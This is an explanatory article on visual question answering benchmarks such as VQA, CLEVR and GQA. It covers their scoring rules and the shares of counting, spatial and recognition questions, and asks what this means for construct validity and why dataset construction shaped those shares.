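# Counting, spatial and recognition questions in visual question answering benchmarks, and what they mean for validity

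## What is a visual question answering benchmark, and what is its score meant to show?

In visual question answering, a system receives an image and a natural-language question about it and returns an answer, usually a word or two. For a photograph of a kitchen table with some apples, a bowl and a cat on it, "How many apples are there?" is a counting question, "Is the bowl to the left of the cat?" is a spatial question, and "What animal is on the table?" is a recognition question. A visual question answering benchmark is a large, fixed set of such questions, with reference answers and a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare different systems on the same material.

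Most of the systems that researchers now test this way are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, lists visual question answering among their standard tasks, alongside captioning and image search. The open-ended form of the task goes back to *VQA* (2015). Agrawal, Lu and colleagues proposed it partly in reaction to captioning, because a vague caption can pass for a good one and captions are hard to grade automatically. A question picks out one detail, and the answer tends to be short (89% of the answers in their photograph set are a single word), so a computer can mark it. They also wanted to help visually impaired people get information from images.

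Critics often say that visual question answering benchmarks concentrate on counting, spatial relations and object recognition, and so give only a partial picture of a model's visual abilities. This complaint concerns both which questions the datasets contain and what conclusions a score supports. The second issue needs some background.

### Four datasets

| Dataset | Images | Source of the questions | Size |
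|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 (2015) | Photographs from the COCO collection, plus clip-art scenes | Crowd workers | 614,163 questions on 204,721 photographs; 150,000 on 50,000 scenes |
| CLEVR (2016) | Computer-rendered scenes of simple solids | A program | 999,968 questions on 100,000 images |
| VQA v2 (2017) | COCO photographs | The VQA v1 questions, most of them paired with a second photograph | About 1.1 million image–question pairs on about 200,000 photographs |
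| GQA (2019) | Photographs from the Visual Genome collection | A program | 22.7 million questions on 113,018 images; 1.7 million in the balanced set |

VQA v2 is a corrected version of VQA v1. For each question, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016, *Making the V in VQA Matter*) asked a worker to find a similar photograph for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times, so it cannot get both right. The workers could not find a suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, so the balancing is incomplete.

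*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) gives up realism for control by using rendered scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Each question has a small program, such as "select the red things, then count them", that produces the correct answer when run on the record of the scene. Johnson and colleagues warned that accuracy on CLEVR is "not an end goal in itself", since a hand-built system could do well there and fail on any real photograph.

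*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) combines real photographs with questions generated from scene graphs, which are records that list an image's objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Hudson and Manning then reduced the share of the most common answers so that guessing would succeed less often.

### How an answer becomes a score

For VQA v1 and v2, ten people answered every question. The score for a model's answer is

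accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Suppose that six of the ten people say there are 4 apples on the table, three say 5 and one says 3. A model that answers "4" or "5" scores 1, "3" scores 0.33, and any other number scores 0. The official calculation is slightly stricter because it averages the formula over the ten ways of leaving one person out. All three people who said 5 remain in seven of those groups, but only two remain in the other three, so "5" scores 0.9. The score for "3" drops to 0.3. With either calculation, a model can get full or nearly full marks for a count that most of the annotators did not give. This leniency makes sense for a question with several fair answers ("white", "tan", "off-white"), but it is a bit odd for counting.

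The rule is also strict about wording. The scoring software standardizes capitals, articles and punctuation, turns number words into digits, and then requires an exact match, so a synonym counts as a mistake. Agrawal and colleagues rejected softer matching by word similarity because it tends to group words like "left" and "right", which would have ruined the spatial questions. People who could see the photographs scored only 83.3% on VQA v1 under this rule, so 100% is not a realistic ceiling. They scored 95.8% on yes/no questions, but 72.7% on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number.

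CLEVR and GQA take the correct answer to each question from a record of the scene, and their basic score is the share of questions a model gets right. Hudson and Manning found that people scored 89.3% on GQA, using the majority of five answers to each of 4,000 questions.

### Some terms

A *question type* is the ability that a question is supposed to test, such as counting, colour or spatial relation. Nobody can tell this from a question with certainty, so each dataset uses a proxy. VQA v1 uses the question's opening words ("how many", "is there"), while CLEVR and GQA use the structure of the underlying program. An *answer type* is the form of the answer, which VQA v1 and v2 sort into yes/no, number and other. The two are easy to confuse, as with "Are there four apples?", which requires counting but has the answer type yes/no.

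A *spatial question* is about where things are relative to each other or to the image frame. Relation questions are a broader category that also includes questions about actions, such as "What is the girl wearing?"

A *language prior* is a regularity linking questions to answers that lets a model guess the answer without using the image. Goyal and colleagues point out that "2" is the correct answer to 39% of the VQA v1 questions that begin with "How many". A *blind baseline* is a model that receives the question but not the image, and its score measures how well such guessing works. The best blind network in the original VQA v1 experiments scored 50.4%, while the version that also received the image scored 57.8%.

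### Who still reports VQA v2 and GQA

Both datasets are old for the field. Researchers still report scores on them, but often for purposes that have little to do with comparing models' visual ability.

In 2026, researchers working on visual token pruning often use VQA v2 and GQA to measure how much accuracy a model keeps after pruning. A vision-language model turns an image into hundreds or thousands of vectors, called visual tokens, and pruning discards most of them to save computation. In *An AI4AI Framework for Visual Token Pruning* (2026), the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 78.5 on VQA v2 and 61.9 on GQA with all 576 tokens, and 73.9 and 57.3 when the paper's own method cuts them to 32. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) makes the same comparison with the related LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which scores 81.3 and 62.7 with 2,880 tokens and 79.1 and 62.0 with 640. *Who Speaks for the Pruned?* (2026) and *Moving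 Beyond Diversity* (2026) use the two datasets in the same way. The stated reason for using VQA v2 in *QCPruner* (2026) is that it offers a broad test "across diverse question types".

For this purpose, the score only has to fall when pruning removes something useful; it does not have to be a full measure of vision. Even so, a small fall is ambiguous. If the score falls by less than five points after pruning discards 94% of the tokens, the method may have kept the right ones, or many of the questions may never have needed much detail. *How Much Can We Prune?* (2026) argues that LLaVA, the usual choice in earlier pruning work, is an older design that no longer represents current systems, and tests Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 instead.

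Developers also use VQA v2 as a routine check. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Kamath, Ferret and colleagues, 2025) gives VQA v2 scores for Google's open Gemma 3 models after pre-training, after fine-tuning on individual benchmarks and after instruction tuning. VQA v2 is one of fifteen image tests in the table of pre-training results.

Larger test suites also reuse these datasets. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.4 on GQA and 16.6 on a task built from VQA v2. The model turns inputs into vectors and retrieves the text with the closest vector instead of writing an answer, so its scores are not comparable with LLaVA's, even though 61.4 is close to LLaVA's 61.9.

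Researchers also use GQA for purposes other than ranking models. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) takes six kinds of question from it, with at least 900 usable examples of each, to trace how visual information moves through a model's layers. The paper uses GQA because its scene graphs show where in the picture the relevant object is.

### What makes a score good evidence

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly and have to infer them from tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to 445 benchmarks for language models, including some that use images, and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Construct validity can be divided into parts that are easier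 to check, three of which matter most for visual question answering.

A test has content validity if its items represent all the important aspects of the ability it is meant to measure. A vision test made up entirely of colour questions would lack content validity, however precisely it measured colour vision. GQA's published list of question types has no counting type, so a GQA score is poor evidence about counting.

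Convergent validity concerns agreement. If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. The pruning results give a small example. Three of the methods in *An AI4AI Framework for Visual Token Pruning* score 68.6, 71.2 and 73.9 on VQA v2, and the same three score 54.5, 54.9 and 57.3 on GQA, in the same order. That is mildly encouraging, but these are three trimmed versions of a single model. Hudson and Manning looked for a connection differently, by training a network on GQA and testing it on VQA. It scored 52.1%, against 68.3% for the same network trained on VQA. They read this as a sign that GQA's generated questions are a good proxy for human ones. It does show overlap, but a gap of 16 points also leaves plenty of room for the two datasets to be testing different things. (The companion idea, discriminant validity, is that a test should *not*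 track abilities it is not about. A blind baseline is a crude check of that, since a high blind score means that the test partly rewards knowledge of language.)

Criterion validity is the degree to which a test's scores agree with an outside measure that people already trust. For a counting test, that measure might be the same model's error rate when it counts boxes on real warehouse shelves. For VQA v1, given its stated purpose, a natural measure would be how often a model gives blind users an answer they can act on.

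### Three claims that a score may have to support

People ask very different things of the same number, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

VQA v2 scores support well the modest claim that one model beats another on this test. After fine-tuning, the largest Gemma 3 model scores 85.1 and the largest PaliGemma 2, an earlier Google model, scores 85.8. With 100,000 questions or more, the sampling error of each score is about a tenth of a point, so the 0.7-point gap is probably not luck. But the result applies only to this test, and the overall scores don't show which questions made the difference.

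A total score cannot establish that a model can count, because counting questions are only part of the total. A separate counting test is better, but its scores also need careful interpretation. After pre-training, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scores 71.2 on VQA v2 and 17.8 on CountBench, a set of counting questions. The low CountBench score probably reflects unfamiliarity with the expected form of answer as much as counting ability. Kamath and colleagues gave the pre-trained models four worked examples for VQA v2 and none for CountBench. The smaller 4-billion-parameter model scores 26.1 on CountBench, and the 12-billion-parameter model reaches 83.5 there after fine-tuning.

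Readers most want a benchmark score to show that a model sees well, and this claim is also the hardest for a benchmark to support. The benchmark needs broad content, and its score needs to reflect sight more than familiarity with the test. The largest Gemma 3 model scores 72.9 on VQA v2 after pre-training and 85.1 after fine-tuning. Some of that gain may be better vision, but a good part presumably comes from practice at phrasing answers the way the annotators did.

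Comparing models with people is also difficult, because many benchmarks lack a human score and people's scores depend on the viewing conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 reports that introduce visual question answering benchmarks and found no human score in 52 of them. They then had 153 people answer questions from ten benchmarks (not including VQA v2 or GQA) under different viewing conditions. People who read the question first and had unlimited time to look at the image scored 14 points higher than people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 scored higher than the people who saw the image briefly, and 6 scored higher than those with unlimited time.

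## How many questions in VQA and GQA are about counting or spatial relations?

About one in eight questions in VQA v1 has a number as its answer, and about one in twelve in VQA v2 is spatial. In GQA, over a fifth of the questions are spatial and none are counting questions. The common complaint that these benchmarks concentrate on counting, spatial relations and object recognition is therefore only partly right about VQA and GQA, in different ways.

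### VQA v1 and v2

Agrawal and colleagues grouped the VQA v1 questions by their first word or two and published the share of each group. The 21 openings in their list cover about 83% of the questions on photographs. Here are the nine most common, plus "why":

| Opening words | Share of VQA v1 questions |
|---|---|
| What is | 13.84% |
| How many | 10.28% |
| Is the | 10.16% |
| What color | 8.98% |
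| Is this | 8.26% |
| Are | 7.57% |
| Is there | 3.60% |
| Where | 2.90% |
| Does | 2.75% |
| Why | 1.20% |

"How many" is the second most common opening, which may be where the complaint about counting comes from. The ranking makes counting look more common than it is, because most counting questions start with "how many", while yes/no questions start in many different ways. Together, "is the", "is this", "are", "is there", "does" and "do" total 33.5%, more than three times the share of "how many".

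Sorting by answer type leads to the same conclusion. Of the questions about photographs, 38.37% have a yes/no answer, 12.31% have a number, and 49.32% have some other answer. The yes/no and number shares are slightly higher for clip-art scenes, at 40.66% and 14.48%. *Visual Question Answering* (Kafle and Kanan, 2016), a review of the early datasets, also puts the yes/no share at about 38%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) gives 32.37%, but the 38.37% reported by the dataset's creators is safer to use.

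The 10.28% and 12.31% figures only approximate the share of counting questions. Counting can't answer "How many calories are in this pizza?", a VQA v1 question, and "What numbers are repeated in the bus number?", also from VQA, requires reading digits. Some yes/no questions, however, do require counting. These errors partly cancel, so a tenth or a little more is a reasonable estimate. The "how many" group alone contains roughly 63,000 questions, or nearly one for every three photographs.

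The opening words of a question are a poor guide to whether it is spatial. "Where" questions are often answered with just a kind of place, such as "outside". "What is just under the tree?" is spatial, but it starts with "what is", as do thousands of questions that are not. Searching for prepositions doesn't work well either. Agrawal and colleagues found that "in" and "on" are relatively more common in the questions and answers than in captions of the same images, but these words also appear in questions that aren't spatial, such as "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?" The best available figure comes from Hudson and Manning, who put the spatial share of VQA v2 at 8%.

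VQA v2 reuses the VQA v1 questions, so its share of counting questions is presumably similar. If so, counting and spatial questions together make up about a fifth of VQA, which is too small a share to say that the benchmark concentrates on them.

Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) made the opposite complaint, that VQA v2 lacks questions that challenge a model's ability to count. Their paper, *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, tests how well models cope with blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images, using 16,000 question–answer pairs from the dataset. They found that most questions in this sample start with "what", "is" or "are". But the sample does include some counting questions, since the paper reports accuracy on "how many" questions as a separate category. If the sample resembles VQA v1, about 1,600 of its questions, or a tenth, should be of this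 kind. Whether that is too many or too few depends on how much counting a general test of vision ought to contain.

### GQA

Hudson and Manning compared GQA with VQA v2 directly:

| Kind of question | VQA v2 | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | 19.5% | 51.6% |
| Spatial | 8% | 22.4% |
| Logical | 6% | 19% |
| Comparative | 1% | 3% |
| Compositional | 3% | 52% |

Logical questions combine conditions with "and" or "or", and compositional questions chain several steps. The categories overlap, so the GQA column adds up to 148%. For example, the GQA question "What is the woman to the right of the boat holding?" belongs in at least three rows because it contains a spatial relation, involves an action, and is compositional, since a model has to find the boat before it can find the woman.

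The spatial part of the complaint is fair for GQA. Spatial questions make up nearly three times as large a share of GQA as of VQA v2, and more than half of GQA's questions are about relations of some kind.

None of GQA's question types calls for a count. Hudson and Manning published a catalogue of all 23 types, with a program template and an example for each. Three are about the scene as a whole ("Is it cloudy today?"), four are about the attributes of an object ("Is the apple red?"), and two are about which member of a category an object is ("What kind of fruit is on the table?"). Another three concern whether objects are present, five concern relations, and six compare objects with each other. The closest to counting is "Are all the people there the same gender?", which requires a model to check everyone in the picture but not to know how many people there are. CLEVR, which partly inspired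 GQA, does include a counting function among its basic operations.

GQA's spatial questions are rarely about position alone. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, found that over 92% of the questions in GQA's validation set mix several kinds of reasoning. One of their examples is "Are there men to the left of the person that is holding the umbrella?" To answer it, a model has to detect the men, work out who has the umbrella, and tell left from right. A wrong answer could come from an error in any of these steps.

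They set a strict standard for an unmixed question, treating noticing whether an object is present as a separate ability. For a purely spatial test, on which the models they tried did poorly, they therefore kept only GQA questions whose objects were all in the picture. This strict standard probably explains much of the difference between their 92% and Hudson and Manning's 52% for compositional questions. By either figure, most of the 22.4% of GQA questions that count as spatial also test something else.

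### Where counting really is prominent

Counting is more prominent in CLEVR, the dataset of rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders. COCO-QA and Visual Genome are also useful for comparison. To make COCO-QA, Ren, Kiros and Zemel wrote a program that generates questions from the captions of COCO photographs (*Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, 2015). The program turns "A man is riding a horse" into "What is the man riding?" *Visual Genome* (2016), which supplied GQA's photographs, has 1,773,258 questions of its own.

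| Dataset | Question types | Where counting comes in |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Exist, query attribute, compare attribute, count, compare number | Two of the five types |
| COCO-QA (training set) | Object 69.84%, colour 16.59%, number 7.47%, location 6.10% | 7.47% of questions |
| Visual Genome | What, where, when, who, why, how (no yes/no questions) | Somewhere within "how" |

The five types are not equally large, so two of them don't necessarily make up two-fifths of the questions. Still, counting is one of the main reasoning abilities that Johnson and colleagues designed CLEVR to test. They tried to make the counts from zero to ten about equally common as answers, but only partly succeeded. Small numbers come up more often because an image has at most ten objects and a question is usually about only some of them.

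COCO-QA best fits the complaint about object recognition. Seven questions in ten ask for the name of an object, and the shares of each question type are almost the same in the training and test sets. Its location questions are also closer to recognising a place than to judging whether one thing is left of another. Ren and colleagues' program took the answers only from phrases starting with "in" and filtered out clothing, so most answers are places, scenes or large objects that contain smaller ones. Kafle and Kanan criticised COCO-QA for having only four kinds of question, all limited to what people mention in captions.

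Visual Genome requires every question to start with one of six words and excludes yes/no questions to encourage harder ones. The first word is a poor guide to how many questions involve counting, because "How many dogs are there?" and "How is the weather?" both start with "how."

Kabir and colleagues list two datasets made up entirely of counting questions, HowManyQA (111,000 questions) and TallyQA (288,000). Both draw on VQA v2 and Visual Genome, so those two sources evidently contain a fair amount of counting material.

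### Why the shares depend on the sorting method

*NePTune* (2025), a paper on compositional reasoning in vision-language models, gives "Are there more spheres than cubes?" as an example of a CLEVR question. Sorted by its opening words, it belongs with "Are there any dogs?" Sorted by answer type, it is a yes/no question. Sorted by its program, it is a "compare number" question, because the program counts the spheres, counts the cubes and compares the totals. Only the last classification shows that a model has to count to answer it. Anyone who tallied CLEVR's counting questions with the methods that Agrawal and colleagues used for VQA v1 would miss all the questions of this kind.

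Classifying questions by their programs can also miss spatial questions. Johnson and colleagues assign each CLEVR question to a type according to the outermost function in its program, the one that runs last. "What color is the thing right of the red sphere?" ends by looking up a colour, so it is an attribute question. "Is there a large green cube behind the small red sphere?" ends by checking whether a set of objects is empty, so it is an existence question. Both require spatial judgement. None of CLEVR's five types is spatial, even though Johnson and colleagues built four spatial relations (left, right, behind and in front) into the dataset and studied them in detail. A tally by type would therefore wrongly put CLEVR's spatial share at zero.

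GQA handles this somewhat better because it gives each question two labels. The structural label describes the form of the final step, such as verifying something or choosing between two options. The semantic label describes the subject, such as an attribute or a relation. But two labels can't capture everything in a long question either. For example, an object's position in the image frame is classed as an "attribute", along with colour and material. TDIUC, another dataset of questions about photographs, sorts its questions into 12 types by vision task.

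Shares from different datasets are therefore not on a common scale. The 12.31% for VQA v1 is the share of answers that are numbers, while the 7.47% for COCO-QA is the share of questions that a program made by removing a number from a caption. The 8% and 22.4% for spatial questions deserve the most trust because they are the only pair here that the same people measured in both VQA and GQA.

### How much of VQA is recognition?

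Object recognition is the hardest part of the complaint to quantify, because almost every question about an image requires recognising something. Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) make the most useful attempt in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, which divides the questions in VQA into perception questions and reasoning questions. They considered opening words and answer types too coarse for sorting questions. For example, "Is this a banana?" and "Is this a healthy food?" start the same way and have the same answer type, but the second also requires knowledge about nutrition.

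In their definition, a *perception question* is one that a person can answer by counting, or by recognising whether something exists, its physical properties, spatial relations between things, text or symbols, or simple activities. The question must also require no more than one step of reasoning and no common sense beyond what is visible. All other questions, such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", are reasoning questions.

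Selvaraju and colleagues deliberately classify spatial relations as perception. They acknowledge that earlier work treated them as reasoning, since a model has to find both objects before relating them, but they wanted to keep visual understanding separate from knowledge and logic. The definition's limit of one step is a bit awkward, because they also give "How many round yellow objects are to the right of the smallest square object" as an example of very complicated visual understanding that is arguably harder than the banana question. Answering it surely takes more than one step, so under a literal reading of the definition it wouldn't be a perception question.

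To sort the whole dataset, they wrote rules that detect the typical wording of perception questions and removed those questions, which left 18% of VQA as probable reasoning questions. At least two out of three workers agreed with that label 89.25% of the time. After they dropped questions on which the original annotators disagreed too much about the answer, about 13% of the dataset remained. They don't present this set as exhaustive, so the true share of reasoning questions may be higher.

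In an older experiment, Agrawal and colleagues had ten workers vote on whether answering each of 10,000 VQA v1 questions required common sense. At least six of the ten said yes for 18.14% of the questions, which is very close to the 18% from the sorting rules. But at least three said yes for 47.43%, so workers disagreed about many of the questions. The average share of yes votes also varied a lot by question type. It was 16% for "how many" questions, compared with 13% for "what color", 45% for "is this" and 74% for "why".

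Roughly four-fifths of VQA questions are about perception in the broad sense, which includes colours, activities, text, counting and position as well as naming objects. This supports the claim that VQA is mostly about what is visible in the picture. The narrower claim, that the questions are mostly about naming objects, holds for COCO-QA but not for VQA.

### What is rare or absent

Questions that require reading text are rare in VQA and absent from GQA. In VQA v1, questions that begin with "what does" (as in "What does the sign say?") or "what brand" often require reading, and these two groups make up 1.5% of the dataset. Some reading questions start in other ways, so the real share is uncertain. Hudson and Manning state that GQA has no questions that involve reading text. It also has none that depend on outside knowledge.

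Questions about reasons make up 1.20% of VQA v1, or about 7,400 questions. They are weak evidence about a model, because people who could see the image scored only 21.5% on them under the dataset's scoring rule. GQA has no "why" questions, but Visual Genome does, since "why" is one of the six permitted ways to start a question.

Some of the benchmarks include questions about materials. GQA has questions such as "What is the large container made of?" (cardboard), and its catalogue includes a type that compares the materials of two objects. In CLEVR, every object is either metal or rubber, and questions about material are routine. However, the metal is always shiny and the rubber is always matte, so a model only needs to tell shiny from dull to answer them. VQA v1 also has some material questions, such as "What is the mustache made of?", but the published figures include them in the "what is"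 group and don't show their share separately. COCO-QA has no question type for materials.

Hardly any questions in these benchmarks are about what an object is for. Agrawal and colleagues mention "what is" questions that end in "for?", so VQA v1 has at least a few. None of the 23 question types in GQA is about function, and none of the types in CLEVR or COCO-QA is either.

In CLEVR and GQA, depth appears only as an ordering, in questions that use "behind" and "in front of". CLEVR defines one object as behind another if its position on the ground is further along the direction in which the camera points. A model can answer these questions correctly without estimating how far away anything is, and neither dataset has a question type for distance. DAQUAR, a small dataset of indoor scenes from 2014, was the first major one for visual question answering. Even though its images came with depth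 measurements, its questions are mainly about the type, colour and number of objects, according to Ren and colleagues.

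## Why did these question types become so common?

The common question types are mostly the ones that were easy to produce and mark. Crowd workers wrote the VQA v1 questions while looking at a picture, and they tended to ask about things they could see in it. A program generated GQA's questions from lists of labelled objects, so the questions could only cover what was labelled. Both datasets were also designed to have short answers that a computer could check.

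### Stumping a smart robot

Agrawal and colleagues wanted to avoid easy questions, so they tried several ways of requesting questions from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In these pilots, workers wrote questions that they thought a toddler, an alien or a smart robot would have trouble answering. Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) report in *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* that the toddler questions were a bit too easy, while the robot version produced more varied and more difficult ones.

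The final instructions described a robot that could name and locate all the objects in an image. It could also recognise the kind of scene, people's expressions and poses, and properties such as colour and texture. Workers had to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any person could easily answer by looking at the picture but the robot probably could not. For each image, three different workers each wrote one question. The later workers saw the earlier questions and were told that the robot could already answer them. Agrawal and colleagues warned that they would reject repeated questions, questions with several parts, and questions that would suit many other scenes.

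Taken literally, these instructions rule out asking what something is, where it is or what colour it is. Yet "what color" is the fourth most common opening in VQA v1, and the dataset also includes questions such as "Is there food on the table?" The rules for rejecting work may be one reason. They covered repetition and vagueness, but a new question about the colour of a particular shoe broke none of them, even though the robot described in the instructions could supposedly answer it.

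Money may be another reason. Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision*, note that most Mechanical Turk tasks pay a few cents, and that workers trying to earn the most per minute may write trivial questions. They also think the challenge of beating a robot probably kept workers interested and improved their questions.

Writing a good question was also hard. The question had to be easy for any person but hard for a robot that already recognised nearly everything in the picture, and most people have little idea what is difficult for machines. Counting was an obvious choice because it was not among the robot's listed abilities. "How many zebras are there?" therefore follows the instructions better than "What color is the shoe?", which may help explain why "how many" is the second most common opening.

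Other workers later judged many of the questions to be easy. For each of 10,000 questions, ten people guessed the youngest age at which someone could answer it. About 15% of the guesses were three to four years, and about 40% were five to eight. The average was 7.7 years for "how many" questions and 6.6 for "what color", compared with 11.2 for "why". As Zitnick and colleagues point out, the people guessing probably knew little about child development, so the ages are only useful for comparing questions. Some of the question writers did come up with harder questions, such as "What government document is needed to partake in this activity?"

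Workers used the same interface to write questions about VQA v1's photographs and its clip-art scenes, and the distribution of opening words was very similar for both. This suggests that the task and people's habits mattered more than the style of picture. But both kinds of picture contain many separate things, which prompts people to ask how many there are of something or what is next to it. COCO's collectors looked for photographs with multiple objects, and the clip-art scenes came from a kit of over 100 objects and 31 animals.

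Some dataset designers asked for simple question types. *Visual Question Answering: A Survey of Methods and Datasets* (Wu, Teney and colleagues, 2016) reports that the people who wrote questions for DAQUAR, an early dataset of indoor scenes, were told to focus on basic colours, numbers and objects.

### Asking about what is there

People who see a picture before they write a question mostly ask about what is in it. Goyal and colleagues call this a "visual priming bias". Their example is that people ask whether there is a clock tower only when they can see one. In VQA v1, the answer is "yes" to 98% of the questions that start with "Is there a clock". *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (Kafle and Kanan, 2017) reports 79% for all questions that start with "Is there a".

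Workers showed the same habit with counting questions, noticing a group of something in the picture and asking how many there were. In the published list of common VQA v1 answers, "2" appears 80,031 times and "0" only 8,812 times. If workers had picked objects at random, "0" would be the usual answer to "How many?", because any photograph lacks far more kinds of object than it contains.

Dataset makers can collect questions without showing people the material. Kovashka and colleagues describe a film question dataset whose makers gave workers written plot summaries instead of the films, to encourage questions about the story. The makers also paid workers by the hour. Using summaries doesn't transfer well to a test of vision, because the resulting questions may not depend on anything visible.

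*Visual Genome* gave workers a short description of one region of the picture for some of its questions. A worker who read "yellow fire hydrant" could then write "What color is the fire hydrant?" This is close to GQA's method, which turns labels into questions mechanically.

### Turning a scene graph into questions

GQA's scene graphs come from Visual Genome. Workers wrote an average of 42 short descriptions of different regions of each image, and the collectors extracted objects, attributes and relations from them. "Yellow fire hydrant" gives an object and an attribute. "Man jumping over fire hydrant" gives a second object and a relation between the two. Together these form the image's scene graph, which has an average of 21 objects and 18 relations. The graph therefore records what people thought worth mentioning, which is usually less than what the image contains.

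Hudson and Manning first cleaned up these records, whose free-form labels were messy. Kafle and Kanan found that the same gadget could appear as "xbox controller", "joystick" or "game controller", and that Visual Genome had linked some game controllers to "accountant" when matching labels to dictionary senses. Hudson and Manning fixed typos, merged synonyms and removed odd relations such as a hand "hugging" a bear, which left 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations.

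Their program then picks one of 524 question patterns. They wrote 250 by hand and made the other 274 from VQA v1 questions by replacing specific words with blanks. For example, "What color is the apple?" becomes a pattern with one blank for the kind of attribute and another for the object.

Next, the program fills the blanks from the scene graph. It can refer to an object directly ("the apple") or by its relation to another object ("the apple to the left of the white refrigerator"). These nested references make many GQA questions long. Yes/no questions and questions with two options also need plausible wrong choices, such as green for a red apple. The program avoids questions that reveal their own answer, such as "What color is the red apple?"

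Each question also has a program that computes the answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the steps are:

1. Find the tables in the scene graph.
2. Keep the white one.
3. Follow the relation "on" to the apple.
4. Look up the apple's colour.

If the scene graph lists the apple as red, the answer is "red". Finally, Hudson and Manning made the most common answers less frequent and removed near-duplicate questions.

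Every step in this example deals with an object, an attribute or a relation, because a scene graph contains nothing else. The only significant additions are questions about the whole scene, such as the weather or the type of place, and these also depend on labels that Hudson and Manning inferred from the objects present. The graph does not record what a tool is for, how far away a tree is or why a woman is holding an umbrella, so the program cannot generate questions about these things. Hudson and Manning acknowledge that they concentrated on multi-step factual questions and did not try to cover every type.

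### Why left and right are cheap

Each object in the scene graph has a bounding box, a rectangle that marks its position in the image. A computer can often tell which of two objects is further left by comparing their boxes, so it can add these relations without extra human work. The 21 objects in an average image form 210 pairs, while people described 18 relations. Hudson and Manning added a relation only where they could determine it safely, which excludes many pairs but still leaves a large number. Their chart of the most common relations in GQA omits left and right, presumably because these are far more common than the rest.

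This probably explains much of why GQA has so many more spatial questions than VQA v2. It also affects which spatial relations the questions cover. Kafle and Kanan generated questions from bounding boxes for TDIUC, their dataset with 12 question types. For left and right, they needed rules to exclude pairs that overlapped too much, sat at different heights or were too far apart. They also tried above and below, but the results were unreliable.

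Spatial questions are harder to generate when some labels are missing and cannot be worked out from the rest. *AGQA* (2021) applies the scene-graph method to videos. It includes spatial questions for only the 70% of videos in which enough objects had a spatial label, because missing spatial relations were hard to infer from the other labels.

### Why GQA probably has no counting questions

Hudson and Manning say that GQA leaves out "why" questions, reading and outside knowledge, but they do not explain why it has no counting questions. They had counting questions to copy, since over half of their question patterns came from VQA v1, where "how many" is very common. The most likely explanation is that their scene graphs are not complete enough to count from.

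Different questions need different things from the record:

| Question | What the record must contain | Could GQA's scene graphs supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| What color is the apple? | The apple and its colour | Usually |
| Is the apple left of the bowl? | The positions of both | Yes, from the bounding boxes |
| Is there a pear? (No) | Every pear, if there are any | Only after an extra check |
| How many apples are there? | Every apple, listed exactly once | Not reliably |
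| What is the knife for? | The knife's purpose | No |

Missing labels affect counts much more than most other answers. Suppose a picture has five apples, and each has a 90% chance of being in the scene graph, independently of the others. "Is there an apple?" would get the right answer almost every time, because one labelled apple is enough. "How many apples are there?" would get the right answer only if all five are labelled, which happens 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. The real rate of missing labels is surely different, and people probably skip objects more often in crowded scenes, but the chance of missing at least one always rises with the number of objects. Duplicate labels cause the opposite error, making the count too high.

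Hudson and Manning acknowledge that Visual Genome "cannot guarantee full coverage". When a question required an object to be absent or unique, they ran an object detector over the image to confirm it. They also avoided asking about relations that tend to have several correct answers, such as what is on a table. A detector can give reasonable assurance that there are no pears or only one apple. Confirming that there are exactly seven apples is harder, since the detector must find every one and count none twice.

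Kafle and Kanan faced the same choice and included counting in TDIUC, but they didn't generate the counting questions from Visual Genome. They describe its labels as "non-exhaustive and duplicated" and used them to generate only colour and position questions. For generated counting questions they used COCO's annotations, which outline the individual instances of a fixed set of object categories, and skipped objects smaller than 2,000 pixels. Overall, they generated 1,286,624 questions from COCO and only 6,391 from Visual Genome. This is the best support for the explanation, although their complaint was about generating any questions from Visual Genome, not just counting questions.

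GQA questions such as "Are all the people there the same gender?" are slight evidence against this explanation, because they also depend on everyone having a label. But a missing label always changes a count, while it changes the answer to this question only if the unlabeled person's gender differs from the others'. Hudson and Manning may also have left out counting because they cared more about questions with several steps. That seems less likely to be the whole reason, since CLEVR, which inspired them, combines counting with long chains of reasoning.

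### Exact counts in CLEVR

For CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues used a program that first generates a random scene graph and then renders an image from it, so the graph is a complete record of the scene. The correct answer to a counting question can therefore be computed from the graph without human annotation, however many objects there are.

Johnson and colleagues could also arrange the scenes to suit the questions. No two objects intersect, every object is at least partly visible, and the centres of any two objects are a minimum distance apart in the image, which makes left and right less ambiguous. But the meaning of an everyday spatial word such as "behind" depends on the viewpoint and context as well as the objects' positions. They found it difficult to generate questions that matched ordinary usage, so they settled for a simple geometric rule.

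The questions come from 90 families, each with one program template and about four ways to phrase it. The generator rejects combinations that make bad questions. For example, "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no single answer if several cubes are to the right of the sphere. If the picture has only one cube, mentioning the sphere is unnecessary, and a model could answer without judging position.

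It is easy to keep a perfect record of the objects in a scene that contains only cubes, spheres and cylinders, but in a real kitchen somebody has to find every apple before counting them.

### The pull of short answers

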